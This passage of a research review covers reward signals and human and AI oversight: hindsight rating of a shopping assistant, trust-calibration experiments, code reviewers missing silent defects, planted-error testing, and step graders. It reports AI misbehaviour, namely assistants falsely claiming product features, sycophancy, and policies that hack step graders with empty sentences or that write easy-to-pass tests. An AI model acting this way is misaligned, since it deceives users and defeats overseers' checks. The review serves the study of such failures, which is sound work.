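One remedy is to let raters see what a response leads to before they rate it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried this with a shopping assistant in *RLHS*. Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and only the assistant can see each product's features. If the assistant falsely says a set has 8K, the shopper buys it and gives a high rating before finding out that the claim was false. In the paper's method, hindsight simulation, a language model predicts what the shopper will do and what will follow, and the rater sees this prediction before scoring the conversation.

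The researchers measured how well each shopper actually did:

utility = 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying an unsuitable product, and otherwise the lowest suitable price ÷ the price paid

A shopper who pays $1,250 when a suitable set was available for $1,000 gets a score of 0.8. During training, another language model simulated the raters. Liang and colleagues then had 200 people each use one of two assistants, rate it, learn whether their purchase met the requirement, and rate the assistant again.

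| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before seeing the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after seeing the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (choosing to return the product) | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two assistants almost equally before they saw the result. A company relying on those ratings would have had little reason to prefer the assistant that served its customers far better.

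The method can work with a fairly weak simulator. In tests with simulated shoppers, a model trained on immediate ratings ended with a utility of −0.71. Training with hindsight from a 70-billion-parameter simulator raised this to 0.18, and using the assistant's own 7-billion-parameter model as the simulator raised it to 0.12. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the simulator's ability to work without seeing the assistant's sales talk, which prevents that talk from making the predictions more favorable.

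That protects against only one kind of error. If the simulator consistently overestimates how long a brand will last, recommending that brand will earn good hindsight ratings, and the policy can learn to recommend it. In the experiment, the important consequence was whether a product had a listed feature, but for advice about a medical treatment or a research plan, the simulated consequence is a forecast. Someone has to compare those forecasts with real outcomes before trusting them.

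The simulation also has to run for long enough. Suppose that benefits range from 0 to 1 per step and that each step counts for a fraction γ of the one before. A result in the paper implies that if the rater sees N steps of consequences, the comparison between two policies can be off by at most

γ^(N+1) ÷ (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9, the largest possible total is 10. Showing a rater ten simulated steps leaves a possible error of about 3.1, while showing fifty leaves about 0.05. These errors cover only what happens after the simulation stops, and assume the simulation is accurate up to that point. An assistant whose bad advice causes harm at step 30 would still look good to a rater who saw only the first ten steps.

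Seeing real consequences doesn't always correct people's beliefs either. Sharma and colleagues found about 50 cases in which users came to believe conspiracy theories or other distortions that Claude had supported. Many appeared to act on these beliefs, with results such as lost money and damaged relationships, but most still held them when the conversation ended.

### What approval measures well

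Approval can still be a good reward when the goal is a friendly reply, because the user's reaction is then the outcome, and no later event could prove it wrong. Han and colleagues' reward model predicted this reaction well. Its average score for each of ten chatbot versions had a correlation of 0.95 with the hearts that version received. They say the reward model mainly captures positive tone, and it became harmful when training gave tone too much weight. Even when tone is the goal, a policy can overdo whatever earned approval in the past, as the repeated goodbyes show.

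For some goals, the only outcome to measure is a person's considered view. No test can determine whether a wedding speech suits the couple, or whether a job is worth moving away from family. Sharma and colleagues argue that an AI system that replaces a user's values with its own can disempower that user, even if it is meant to help. For such goals, ignoring people's approval would be a worse mistake than relying on it.

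But people's later judgment can differ from their first reaction. In about 50 other cases, users sent personal messages that Claude had drafted or coached, and many quickly regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The higher ratings for such conversations could mean that users misjudge their own interests in the moment, or that many people want to hand over some decisions. Asking the same people again a week later would help distinguish these explanations. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawn update, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That is a sensible aim, but Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals, such as whether users keep coming back, are much harder to predict from individual replies.

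The GPT-4o episode also counts in favour of human judgment. The expert testers who felt that something was off were right, although they had no metric to support them. They had spent a lot of time with the model and knew how OpenAI wanted it to behave, whereas most users were reacting to a single reply.

### Testing what raters can perceive

A developer can find out which qualities approval measures by testing the raters before training on their verdicts. The test takes one quality at a time, because a rater may be excellent on tone and hopeless on accuracy. Some answers are fairly predictable:

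| Quality | What a rater needs in order to judge it | Perceptible when rating? |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly tone | The reply | Yes |
| Clarity | The reply, and a question to check understanding | Mostly |
| Accurate quotation | The source, and time to find the passage | Only with the source |
| Code that handles unusual inputs | Thorough tests | Rarely in ten minutes |
| A completed booking | The booking system's records | Not from the conversation |
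| Advice that works out well | Later events | No |

For the rest, the developer can collect 100 outputs with a known defect and 100 without it, and show them to raters with the same time limit, tools and documents as in training. J for that quality is the share of good outputs the raters approve minus the share of defective ones they approve. With 200 outputs, the estimate is accurate to within about 13 percentage points, which is enough to distinguish raters who can see the defect from raters who are guessing.

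Some of the defective outputs should be well written. If raters prefer a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy right one, training on their approval will favour fluency over accuracy, even if the raters can spot the error when both answers are equally well written. The developer should also repeat the test with outputs from the trained policy, whose mistakes may be harder to spot.

Finally, some raters should judge the same outputs again after seeing the result or taking time to check them. If few judgments change and J is high, approval is a reasonable reward for that quality. If many change, as they did for the shopping assistant trained on immediate ratings, the developer should ask raters only about the qualities they can perceive and find another signal for the rest.

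## Whether overseers learn how far to trust an AI

An overseer who works with the same AI every day can judge its output partly by its track record. Someone who has found that the AI's code is nearly always right but its citations are often invented can skim the code and check the citations. Two experiments from 2026 tested whether people learn from experience how far to trust an AI, and their results seem at first to conflict.

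### Fifty answers with instant feedback

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, recruited 200 people online for a task that took about nine minutes. On each of 50 trials, participants watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw which colour an AI had picked as more numerous and how confident it was. They judged whether the AI was right, learned the answer immediately, and earned a cent for each correct judgement. The colours were equally numerous, so the AI's stated confidence was the only useful cue.

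The AI was right half the time in every group, but its confidence meant different things:

| AI's confidence | Best rule | Accuracy, first 10 trials | Accuracy, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Trust it above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | Trust it above 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | Trust it above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Trust it below 50% | 42% | 69% |

Perfect use of the cue would have given about 97 percent accuracy. People corrected for too much or too little confidence about equally well, but many in the reversed group could not accept that high confidence was a bad sign. In that group, 44 percent failed to get above 60 percent accuracy in the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15 percent in the other groups.

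Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a simple equation. The log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), and

log-odds that the AI is right = b + w × log-odds of its stated confidence

Here b is the person's baseline trust and w is the weight they put on the AI's confidence. After each answer, both change in proportion to how surprising the result was. Participants started with b at about 0.6, which means they took an AI that reported 50 percent confidence to be right about 65 percent of the time. In the overconfident group, b fell to −1.9 and w rose from about 0.5 to about 2.8. These participants first treated a report of 60 percent confidence as a 70 percent chance that the AI was right, but later as about a 32 percent chance. The distributions the experimenters used imply a true figure of about 1 percent. Participants had learned roughly how confident the AI had to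 be before it was more likely right than wrong, but they still underestimated how well its confidence predicted whether it was right.

The experiment met Kahneman and Klein's conditions about as well as any real job could. The cue was extremely reliable and the feedback was instant. The AI's high error rate also helped by giving each participant about 25 errors to learn from. With an AI that errs once in 50 answers, an overseer would need to check about 1,250 answers to see that many errors.

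### Conversations with and without the answer

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave people much less to learn from. In each of four experiments, participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, in most cases an AI assistant that the experimenters had instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the assistant built a record by arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the experimenters measured how often participants switched to its answer.

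In the first experiment, 123 students learned the right answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, which they had been unsure about, an assistant that had always been right persuaded 95 percent of students, one that had been right half the time persuaded 80 percent, and one that had always been wrong persuaded 61 percent. In the second experiment, 128 students followed the same procedure without learning the answers, and the figures were 90, 88 and 89 percent.

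The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to learn the answers or not. It also made persuasion harder by making the fifth question the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the assistant always argued for a wrong answer. Half of the students talked with the assistant, and the others saw only a one-line hint naming an answer.

| Assistant's record | Switched, if told the answers | Switched, if not told |
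|---|---|---|
| Conversation, always right | 67% | 38% |
| Conversation, always wrong | 21% | 48% |
| Hint, always right | 25% | 19% |
| Hint, always wrong | 6% | 16% |

The gap between 38 and 48 percent could easily be chance, so students who did not learn the answers showed no sign of using the assistant's record. Those who did learn the answers relied on that record heavily. But every student who switched in this experiment replaced a correct answer with a false one. Seeing that the assistant had been right four times made students more likely to accept its false answer to the fifth question. A good record is a reason to check an AI less often, but it doesn't protect an overseer when the AI is wrong.

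Students without feedback did notice some falsehoods. In the early conversations, the assistant won 81 percent of disagreements when it argued for the truth and 48 percent when it argued against it. Yet students who had resisted several false claims were no warier of the assistant afterwards. Jones and colleagues suggest that these students were sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. Even students who had reached that conclusion did not always act on it. In the first experiment, they rated the always-wrong assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but most still took its advice on the last question.

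The fourth experiment compared AI advisors with human ones. In the first conversation, before either had a record, the AI won 83 percent of its disagreements and the human advisors won 50 percent of theirs. A good record did not significantly raise the AI's figure, but a mixed record lowered it. Trust in an AI seems to start high and fall when people learn of its mistakes, so it would probably stay high if they never learned of them.

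People may be less gullible at work than these experiments suggest. The assistants were instructed to be as persuasive as possible, most participants were psychology students, nobody earned anything for being right, and four conversations gave participants little experience to judge from. The results are still compatible with those of Li and Steyvers. In both studies, people adjusted their trust when they promptly learned the truth. In the study that withheld it, their own knowledge and the quality of the arguments did not adequately replace it. Neither study tested the usual situation of a reviewer, who learns the truth about a few cases, often late, and mostly about work that someone already suspected.

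### Confidence and detection in code review

Reviewers of real work can at least inspect it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people use a coding agent on six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the supplied checks in two, and had a silent defect in the other two, where it passed the checks but broke one of the task's stated requirements. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had really done, then completed the other three.

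Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. Their average confidence on these tasks barely changed, going from 4.17 to 4.09 out of 5. Their confidence on a particular task was also little indication of whether they had fixed its defect. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect and rated their confidence, they rated it 4 or 5.

Participants checked better in the second round, though not more often. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to keep a running total of a member's charges, but it ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would probably not reveal this. Testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Participants did some checking of their own in 65 of the 71 attempts at tasks with silent defects. They looked into a risk specific to the task in 40 attempts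 and produced evidence of the defect in 35, but they misread the evidence in five of those 35.

No comparison group did the second round without seeing its results, so practice may account for some of the improvement. The catch rate also varied from 8 to 75 percent between tasks, so a reviewer's success with one kind of defect is weak evidence of success with another.

Time spent and self-rated thoroughness were better signs than confidence of whether participants had caught the defect. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 on those where they missed it. They also rated their checking as more thorough when they caught the defect, and this held when the same person caught one defect and missed another. Asking reviewers whether they checked a piece of work more carefully than usual might therefore tell a manager more than asking how sure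 they are.

A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

### Experts who noticed but did not act

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested people with more relevant experience. Twelve experts, all with teaching experience, scored 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI judge's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed with each, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They told the experts that the AI could be wrong, but not that errors had been planted.

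The experts accepted 90 percent of the AI's correct scores and 56 percent of the planted errors, so their J was 0.34. Larger errors were easier to spot, but the experts still missed almost half of those that were four points off, the full width of the scale.

Noticing an AI error rarely led the experts to change their scores. They revised 21 percent of their scores when the AI's score was a planted error and 17 percent when it was correct. They had scored the videos before seeing the AI's opinion, and keeping a sound score is the right response to bad advice. But if the AI's verdict stood unless someone objected, the same reluctance to act would let errors through.

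The AI also caught errors that the experts had missed. The narrator of one biology video placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division. All 12 experts had accepted the explanation, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. Overseers who were simply told to trust the AI less would have lost that correction.

### Which kinds of AI help cause over-reliance

A better aim is to give overseers help that is useful when the AI is right and harmless when it is wrong. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) looked for such help in fact-checking, using 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker that searched the web judged 87.7 percent of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1 percent for individual people. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, its accuracy was only 60.5 percent,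 compared with 71.3 percent for a majority vote of people.

The researchers therefore showed people these harder sentences along with different parts of the AI's work. A separate group of about 70 raters saw each version.

| Help shown to raters | Effect when the AI was right | Effect when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | Accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% | No clear change (61.5% to 64.0%) |
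| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | Accuracy rose to 86% | Accuracy fell |
| Verdict and confidence | Accuracy rose | Accuracy fell |
| Opposing cases for "accurate" and "inaccurate" | No clear change | No clear change |

Only the quotations helped without doing harm. Raters had to judge the quotations for themselves, but they could simply agree with a verdict that came with reasons. Raters who saw verdicts relied on them too much, even though they had read warnings that the verdicts could be wrong.

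In a later round, raters from the same pool had become much more accurate on their own, scoring 82.7 percent across all the sentences. The quotations, which had been the best form of help, no longer made a clear difference, and showing the AI's full reasoning with its verdict and confidence now lowered accuracy. A company that tests its review tools only once, on new staff, may end up giving experienced reviewers help that makes them less accurate.

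### Feedback that people can use

People can also misjudge what an AI contributes to their own work, even when they see every result. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, published in July 2025 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports a randomised trial. Sixteen developers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each task. They expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 percent, but the tasks took 19 percent longer with AI.

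The slowdown is no guide to current tools. METR's follow-up in February 2026 estimated a speed-up of about 18 percent for returning developers and 4 percent for new recruits, though both estimates were very uncertain. METR thought they probably understated the benefit, because many developers would not submit tasks that they might have to do without AI. The original misjudgment still shows that people can get plenty of feedback but, like the doctor with the unwashed hands, lack the comparison they need to learn from it. The developers knew when they had started and finished each task, but they never saw how long the same task would have taken with AI instead of without it, or the reverse.

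Even accurate feedback on outcomes may not correct a person's confidence. In *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and Its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, Sieck and Arkes (2005) studied people who were too sure of their own judgment to make good use of a statistical aid. Learning how individual cases had turned out (outcome feedback) did not correct this. "Enhanced calibration feedback", which showed them the gap between their confidence and their accuracy, reduced their overconfidence, and they then relied more on the aid.

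Participants in Li and Steyvers' experiment learned about the AI's confidence from outcomes alone, but people may find it harder to learn about their own confidence. Participants in the code-review study found out that they had approved faulty code, yet stayed just as confident about the next piece. A single failure is easy to blame on a tricky question or a careless moment.

A summary of many verdicts is harder to explain away than a single failure. Suppose a reviewer has marked 50 pieces of work as "90 percent sure this is fine", and 35 of them turned out to be fine. Any one of the 15 failures might look like bad luck, but together they show that when this reviewer is 90 percent sure, the work is fine only about 70 percent of the time. With 50 cases, chance typically shifts that figure by 6 or 7 points, so a gap of 20 is very unlikely to be due to chance. To produce such a summary, an organisation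 has to record each reviewer's confidence before the outcome is known, which takes a few seconds per verdict.

### Why reviewers miss rare errors

Most of these experiments contained far more errors than an overseer of a good AI system will see. This matters because people are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did.

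Trained professionals show the same effect. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added a set of breast X-rays with known diagnoses to the normal work of a screening clinic, where cancer is rare. Radiologists there missed 30 percent of the cancers in the set, compared with 12 percent when radiologists read the same X-rays in a session where half of the cases were cancers.

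Later experiments by Wolfe's group found that rarity mainly changes how much evidence people want before they report a target, and has little effect on how well they can tell targets from other things. Some of this shift is reasonable. Suppose the experts who judged teaching videos still caught 44 percent of errors and flagged 10 percent of correct scores, but only 1 in 100 of the AI's scores was wrong. Out of 10,000 scores, they would flag 44 real errors and 990 correct scores. About 96 percent of their objections would be mistaken, and anyone who got feedback on them would sensibly learn to object less. But if a missed error is a hundred times as harmful as a false alarm, objecting less would be a mistake. An overseer's willingness to object should reflect the harm each kind of mistake does, which can't be learned from the AI's long run of good work.

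### Planted errors as training

Organisations can supply the missing experience by planting items with known answers. A developer puts some defective outputs into the reviewer's normal queue, tells the reviewer the correct answer after each verdict, and removes those outputs before anyone uses them. Airports do something similar when they add images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags.

There is some direct evidence that this can work. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that short retraining sessions with frequent targets and full feedback helped people stay alert when targets became rare again and the feedback stopped. Several other attempts to make people more alert failed. Since the retraining mainly affected how readily people reported a target, an organisation that copies it should expect more false alarms as well as fewer misses.

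It is much less clear that planted errors teach reviewers to recognise new kinds of failure. Dong and colleagues used planted errors only as a test and did not tell the experts the answers along the way. Dissanayake and colleagues did show participants results, and their checks improved, but this was over six tasks and without a comparison group. None of these studies trained reviewers on planted errors in AI work and then measured how many natural errors they caught. There is therefore a stronger case for using planted errors to test reviewers than to train them.

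The quality of the items limits both uses. Dong and colleagues had to discard 8 of the 34 errors they had planted, for example because the experts disagreed on the right score or because nobody could verify the error from the video alone. In a training programme, such items would have taught reviewers to reject good work. Reviewers can also learn to recognise planted errors by a pattern in how they were made. If the planters always alter a number, reviewers will learn to check numbers. Real failures discovered later make better items. Developers should keep adding recent ones, because Wen and colleagues found that a model trained on human approval can learn to make errors that are harder to see.

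Detecting a rise in a reviewer's catch rate from 44 to 60 percent takes about 150 planted errors before the training and 150 after it, by the earlier formula for comparing two success rates. At ten planted errors a week, testing one reviewer would take about seven months, so it makes more sense to pool results across a team. The test also needs outputs known to be sound, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

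### AI overseers and their confidence

Organisations can test an AI overseer on thousands of items with known answers in a day, and some results suggest that they should. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared over 420 people with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. The questions covered general knowledge, facts, long documents and the detection of deception, including sabotage by AI agents. The model answered 68.9 percent of the 952 questions in the main test correctly, compared with 49.9 percent for a majority vote of people.

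The natural way to combine people and the model is to let the model decide when it is confident and ask people when it is not. This raised accuracy to only 69.3 percent, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9 percent of the questions, so always choosing correctly between them could have raised accuracy by almost nine points over the model alone. The model's confidence could not be used to identify those questions because it was much the same on right and wrong answers. On the deception questions, its confidence was no more likely to be higher on a right answer than on a wrong one.

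Developers can adjust an overseer's confidence figures to fit known results, as Xu and colleagues did. This corrects an overseer that is consistently overconfident, but it can't separate verdicts that were given the same confidence. If a model reported 95 percent confidence in every verdict, adjustment could bring that figure into line with its actual accuracy, but the figure still wouldn't help anyone decide which verdicts to check.

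People did not make up for this. On the questions where the model was least confident, the researchers showed people its two most likely answers, each with an explanation. This raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points when the model's own answer was right, but when it was wrong, by only 5.3 points, which could be chance.

The fact-checking system of Jain and colleagues gave more encouraging results. They measured its confidence by running it 50 times on each sentence and counting how often it reached the same verdict, and this measure was fairly well calibrated. Handing the low-confidence sentences to people raised overall accuracy from 87.7 to 89.3 percent, and to 91.3 percent when those people saw the quotations the AI had found. The two studies used different models and tasks, so the way of measuring confidence probably doesn't fully explain why their results differ. Xu and colleagues tried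 a similar measure, and on deception it did no better than the model's own reports. An AI overseer's confidence therefore needs testing on each kind of work, as a policy's does.

An AI overseer can also fail by becoming too suspicious. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five models judge restaurant recommendations against a user's requirements, with the relevant customer reviews always in view. Some recommendations came with no explanation, and others came with increasingly detailed accounts of how the assistant had checked its work. The models caught at least 99 percent of the errors whatever the explanation, but longer accounts led some models to reject more of the correct recommendations. In the worst case, the share of correct recommendations that a model rejected rose from 58 to 96 percent, which cut its J from about 0.4 to about 0.04. The problem was concentrated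 in the three models with openly available weights, and the two leading commercial models were barely affected.

When the reviews carried no restaurant names, the overseers explained about 60 percent of their mistaken rejections by saying they could not tell which restaurant a review described. Adding the names greatly reduced the mistaken rejections, but some models still rejected more correct work as the accounts got longer. Even the worst of these overseers would have scored nearly perfectly on a test made up only of planted errors. The known-answer set for an AI overseer should therefore include plenty of correct work, along with the same kinds of explanation that the overseer will see in use.

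## Signals that stand in for a missing outcome

Planted items with known answers can test an overseer only on problems that somebody has already solved. When the real outcome is missing, late or too expensive to collect, developers reward a substitute, such as the quality of each step, agreement among a model's own answers, a prediction of the outcome, or an early measure that usually correlates with it. All of these can work for a while, but training reinforces any output that scores well on the substitute, including outputs that would do badly on the real outcome.

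### Grading the steps

A step grader, or process reward model, scores a solution one step at a time. Unlike methods that redistribute a final reward, it adds new information, because someone or something has judged the steps themselves. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) found that rewarding only final answers produced about as many right answers as feedback on steps, with much less labelling, but more of those right answers rested on faulty reasoning. With feedback on steps, or a reward model that imitated it, the share of right answers with faulty reasoning fell to 3.4 percent, from a previous best of 14.0 percent.

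Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained a grader on about 800,000 human judgments of individual solution steps (*Let's Verify Step by Step*, 2023). Choosing among 1,860 attempts at each competition problem, the grader picked a correct one 78.2 percent of the time, compared with 72.4 percent for a grader trained on final answers and 69.6 percent for a majority vote. The labels were expensive, and Gupta and Joshi report that about 20 percent were wrong. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) describes how later researchers automated the labelling with a program that continues a solution many times from a given step and counts how often it reaches the right answer. This saves labour but still requires an answer key.

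Choosing among finished attempts strains a grader much less than training does. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a small Qwen model on 2024 AIME problems, with a step grader's scores as the only reward. Under a grader made by Skywork, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8 while accuracy never passed 4 percent. The team then reworded the trained model's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics:

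| Solutions | Average score from the grader |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.246 |
| Trained model, reworded | 0.472 |
| Trained model, original wording | 0.641 |

Rewording removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43 percent. The rest was probably not sound reasoning either, since accuracy had barely moved.

Before training, the team attacked the graders directly by adding strings of tokens to wrong solutions. This raised the Skywork grader's scores from 0.24 to 0.95 but did not raise the scores of a different grader, made by Qwen. The Qwen grader still failed completely in training. It scores a solution by its worst step, and the policy learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence makes no claims, so it contains no mistakes, and within 100 training steps the policy was earning full reward with 0 percent accuracy. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*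 (2026) describes a similar collapse into empty or very short answers. When the researchers prevented that, the policy put its whole solution into one long step.

AIME problems are far too hard for a model this small, so honest work earned little reward and exploits could easily earn more. In *ScalePRM* (2025), however, a policy trained with a step grader scored 41.1 percent on three mathematics tests, compared with 38 percent for a policy trained on true answers. The grader wrote out its reasoning before judging each step. A policy trained with a version that judged the steps directly scored only 34.0 percent.

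Developers can also limit the cases in which they use the grader. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that consults the step grader only when every attempt in a group fails, because the model can't learn from the outcome reward in that case. In all other cases, the outcome determines the reward. This method avoided the reward hacking that occurred when the same kind of grader supplied the whole reward.

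### Approval that looks ahead

Even a perfect judge of single steps can miss a plan that spans several of them. Ordinary training credits an action with everything that follows, so a policy can learn an early step whose only benefit is that it makes a later check easier to fool. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) proposed a remedy in *MONA*, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval:

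ordinary credit for a step = its own reward + all later rewards

MONA credit for a step = its own reward + the overseer's approval of that step

Under MONA, the overseer considers how useful a step is likely to be later, but training never passes a later result back to an earlier step. In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself, and was rewarded if the program passed. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were easy to pass. With MONA, the reward for the tests depended only on the overseer's opinion of them, so the model gained nothing by making them easy.

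MONA gives up some ability in exchange. If an overseer can't see why an unusual step is good, the policy won't learn to take it, even if it would have led to an excellent result. MONA also doesn't stop a policy from making a single step look better than it is, which is the usual weakness of training on approval. If the overseer learns to approve whatever has preceded high rewards, later results again influence training through that approval.

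### A model's own majority vote

When a model answers the same question many times, its most common answer is usually more reliable than a single attempt. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each question 64 times and trained it by rewarding the answers that matched the most common one. This training used no true answers, but it raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the 2024 AIME from 12.9 to 40.2 percent and Llama-3.1-8B's from 4.6 to 10.0 percent. The Qwen result is less certain because that model may have seen the problems in its original training.

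At the start of the Qwen run, the vote gave the right answer to only 37 percent of the questions, yet 92 percent of the rewards were correct. This was possible because the wrong answers were scattered, and the most common answer made up only 16.6 percent of the total. Suppose a model gives 100 answers to a question, of which 17 agree on one wrong number, 5 are right, and 78 are various other wrong numbers. The vote picks the wrong number, so those 17 answers wrongly get a 1 and the 5 right answers wrongly get a 0. The other 78 correctly get a 0, so 78 percent of the rewards are correct.

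The 92 percent accuracy is less reassuring than it seems, because the untrained model solved about 13 percent of the problems. A verifier that rejected every answer would have been about 87 percent accurate but would have taught the model nothing. In the example, the vote rejects all 5 right answers and accepts 17 of the 95 wrong ones. J is therefore about −0.18, and training on that question makes the model worse at it.

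Some of the benefit seems not to depend on correct votes. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), He, Zuo and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems that its vote almost always got wrong, and its scores on other problems still improved. As with random rewards, training may have strengthened useful habits the model already had.

He and colleagues also explain why long runs collapse. The odds of the majority answer are its probability divided by the probability of all other answers. If training ran to completion on one vote, then

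new odds = old odds × e^(1/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference copy. A real update goes only part of the way, but it goes in the same direction each time. If every update raised the odds by 10 percent, an answer that began with 17 percent of the vote would have 96 percent after 50 updates, whether or not it was right.

This sharpening helps at first, because a model's most common answer is right more often than its average attempt. But the method cannot correct that answer when it is wrong, and the model can also earn reward just by giving more uniform answers. In *ScalePRM*, training on agreement at first worked about as well as training on true answers, then collapsed after 150 steps as the model learned to give identical wrong answers. He and colleagues tuned the method carefully and still saw a collapse by about 1,000 steps. Runs on 128 or fewer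 problems stayed stable for the 600 steps they lasted, but runs on 512 or more collapsed. This is probably because training on a small set changes the answers to those few problems and leaves the model's general behaviour mostly intact.

Average scores can hide the damage. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied the point at which correct answers stop being the majority. Gupta and Joshi report that the three models they studied lost the ability to solve 21.6 percent of the problems and gained it for only 0.7 percent, while average accuracy stayed flat or rose.

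Sampling more answers for a majority vote fixes only some of its errors. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates questions where the model's most common answer is wrong from those where a small sample misses the most common answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30 percent of the time and its most popular wrong answer 25 percent of the time. The right answer leads in about seven out of ten samples of 64 answers, and in about 98 percent of samples of 1,000. If the two percentages are swapped, the larger sample makes a wrong label almost certain.

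### Rescuing the vote with a few checks

A small amount of outside checking can correct much of this. In *JURY-RL*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) had a model write eight answers to each mathematics problem, then tried to prove the most common one in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. If the proof succeeded, training rewarded the answers that matched the proven one. Checking one candidate per problem takes much less work than checking every distinct answer.

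If no proof turned up, the method shifted the reward to the other answers. Suppose four of the eight say A, three say B and one says C, and the system can't prove A. Each B then gets about +0.09, C gets about −0.25, and each A gets almost nothing, so training in effect backs the runner-up. Chen and colleagues compared this rule with several others, using average scores on nine tests:

| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
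|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 24.0 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| True answers | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |
| Majority vote alone | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |
| Proof, or no reward if none found | 33.5 | 30.6 | 43.2 |
| Proof, or the runner-up rule | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |
| Proof, or the vote if none found | 28.3 | 30.6 | 34.2 |

The runner-up rule roughly matched training on true answers. For the last row, Chen and colleagues conclude that falling back on the vote is worse than plain voting. But as they describe it, the fallback rule rewards exactly the same answers as plain voting, so the gap of up to 7 points must have another cause. Perhaps one run collapsed and the other didn't. If chance can make that much difference, the smaller gaps in the table are weak evidence about which rule is best.

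The proof system also accepted some wrong answers. Of the answers it accepted, 84.5 percent were right, compared with 75.9 percent for a language model acting as judge. Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but software must first translate the problem into that statement, and the translation can be wrong.

Even an inaccurate checker can help if it only adjusts the weights in a vote among answers. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gave extra weight to answers that a tool confirmed. Gupta and Joshi report that only 25 to 39 percent of the tool's confirmations were correct, yet training on the weighted votes beat training on unweighted votes in all 15 comparisons. Discarding every answer that the tool did not confirm made results worse.

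People can also supply the checks. In another study that Gupta and Joshi describe, true labels for 20 percent of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems well, but not when they chose at random. This may be because random labels correct fewer errors. If the vote is wrong on 300 of 1,000 problems, 200 random labels will correct about 60 of those errors, while 200 well-chosen ones could correct up to 200. But the wrong votes are hard to find in advance, since a model can consistently give the same wrong answer.

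### A predictor that learns from real results

When real outcomes are expensive to get, a model can predict them and developers can check some of the predictions. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to propose changes to the way other language models learn. Testing a proposal means training a model with it, which can take 45 GPU-hours even for a fairly small model. At that rate, testing the 25,600 proposals in a typical training run would cost over $16 million.

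The team instead gave OpenAI's GPT-6-sol the records of 100 real experiments, had it predict the gain from each new proposal, and used the predictions as the reward. At four points in training, the team tested between 31 and 38 of the proposals that the predictor rated highest and added the results to its records. For comparison, the team trained another policy with a predictor whose records never changed.

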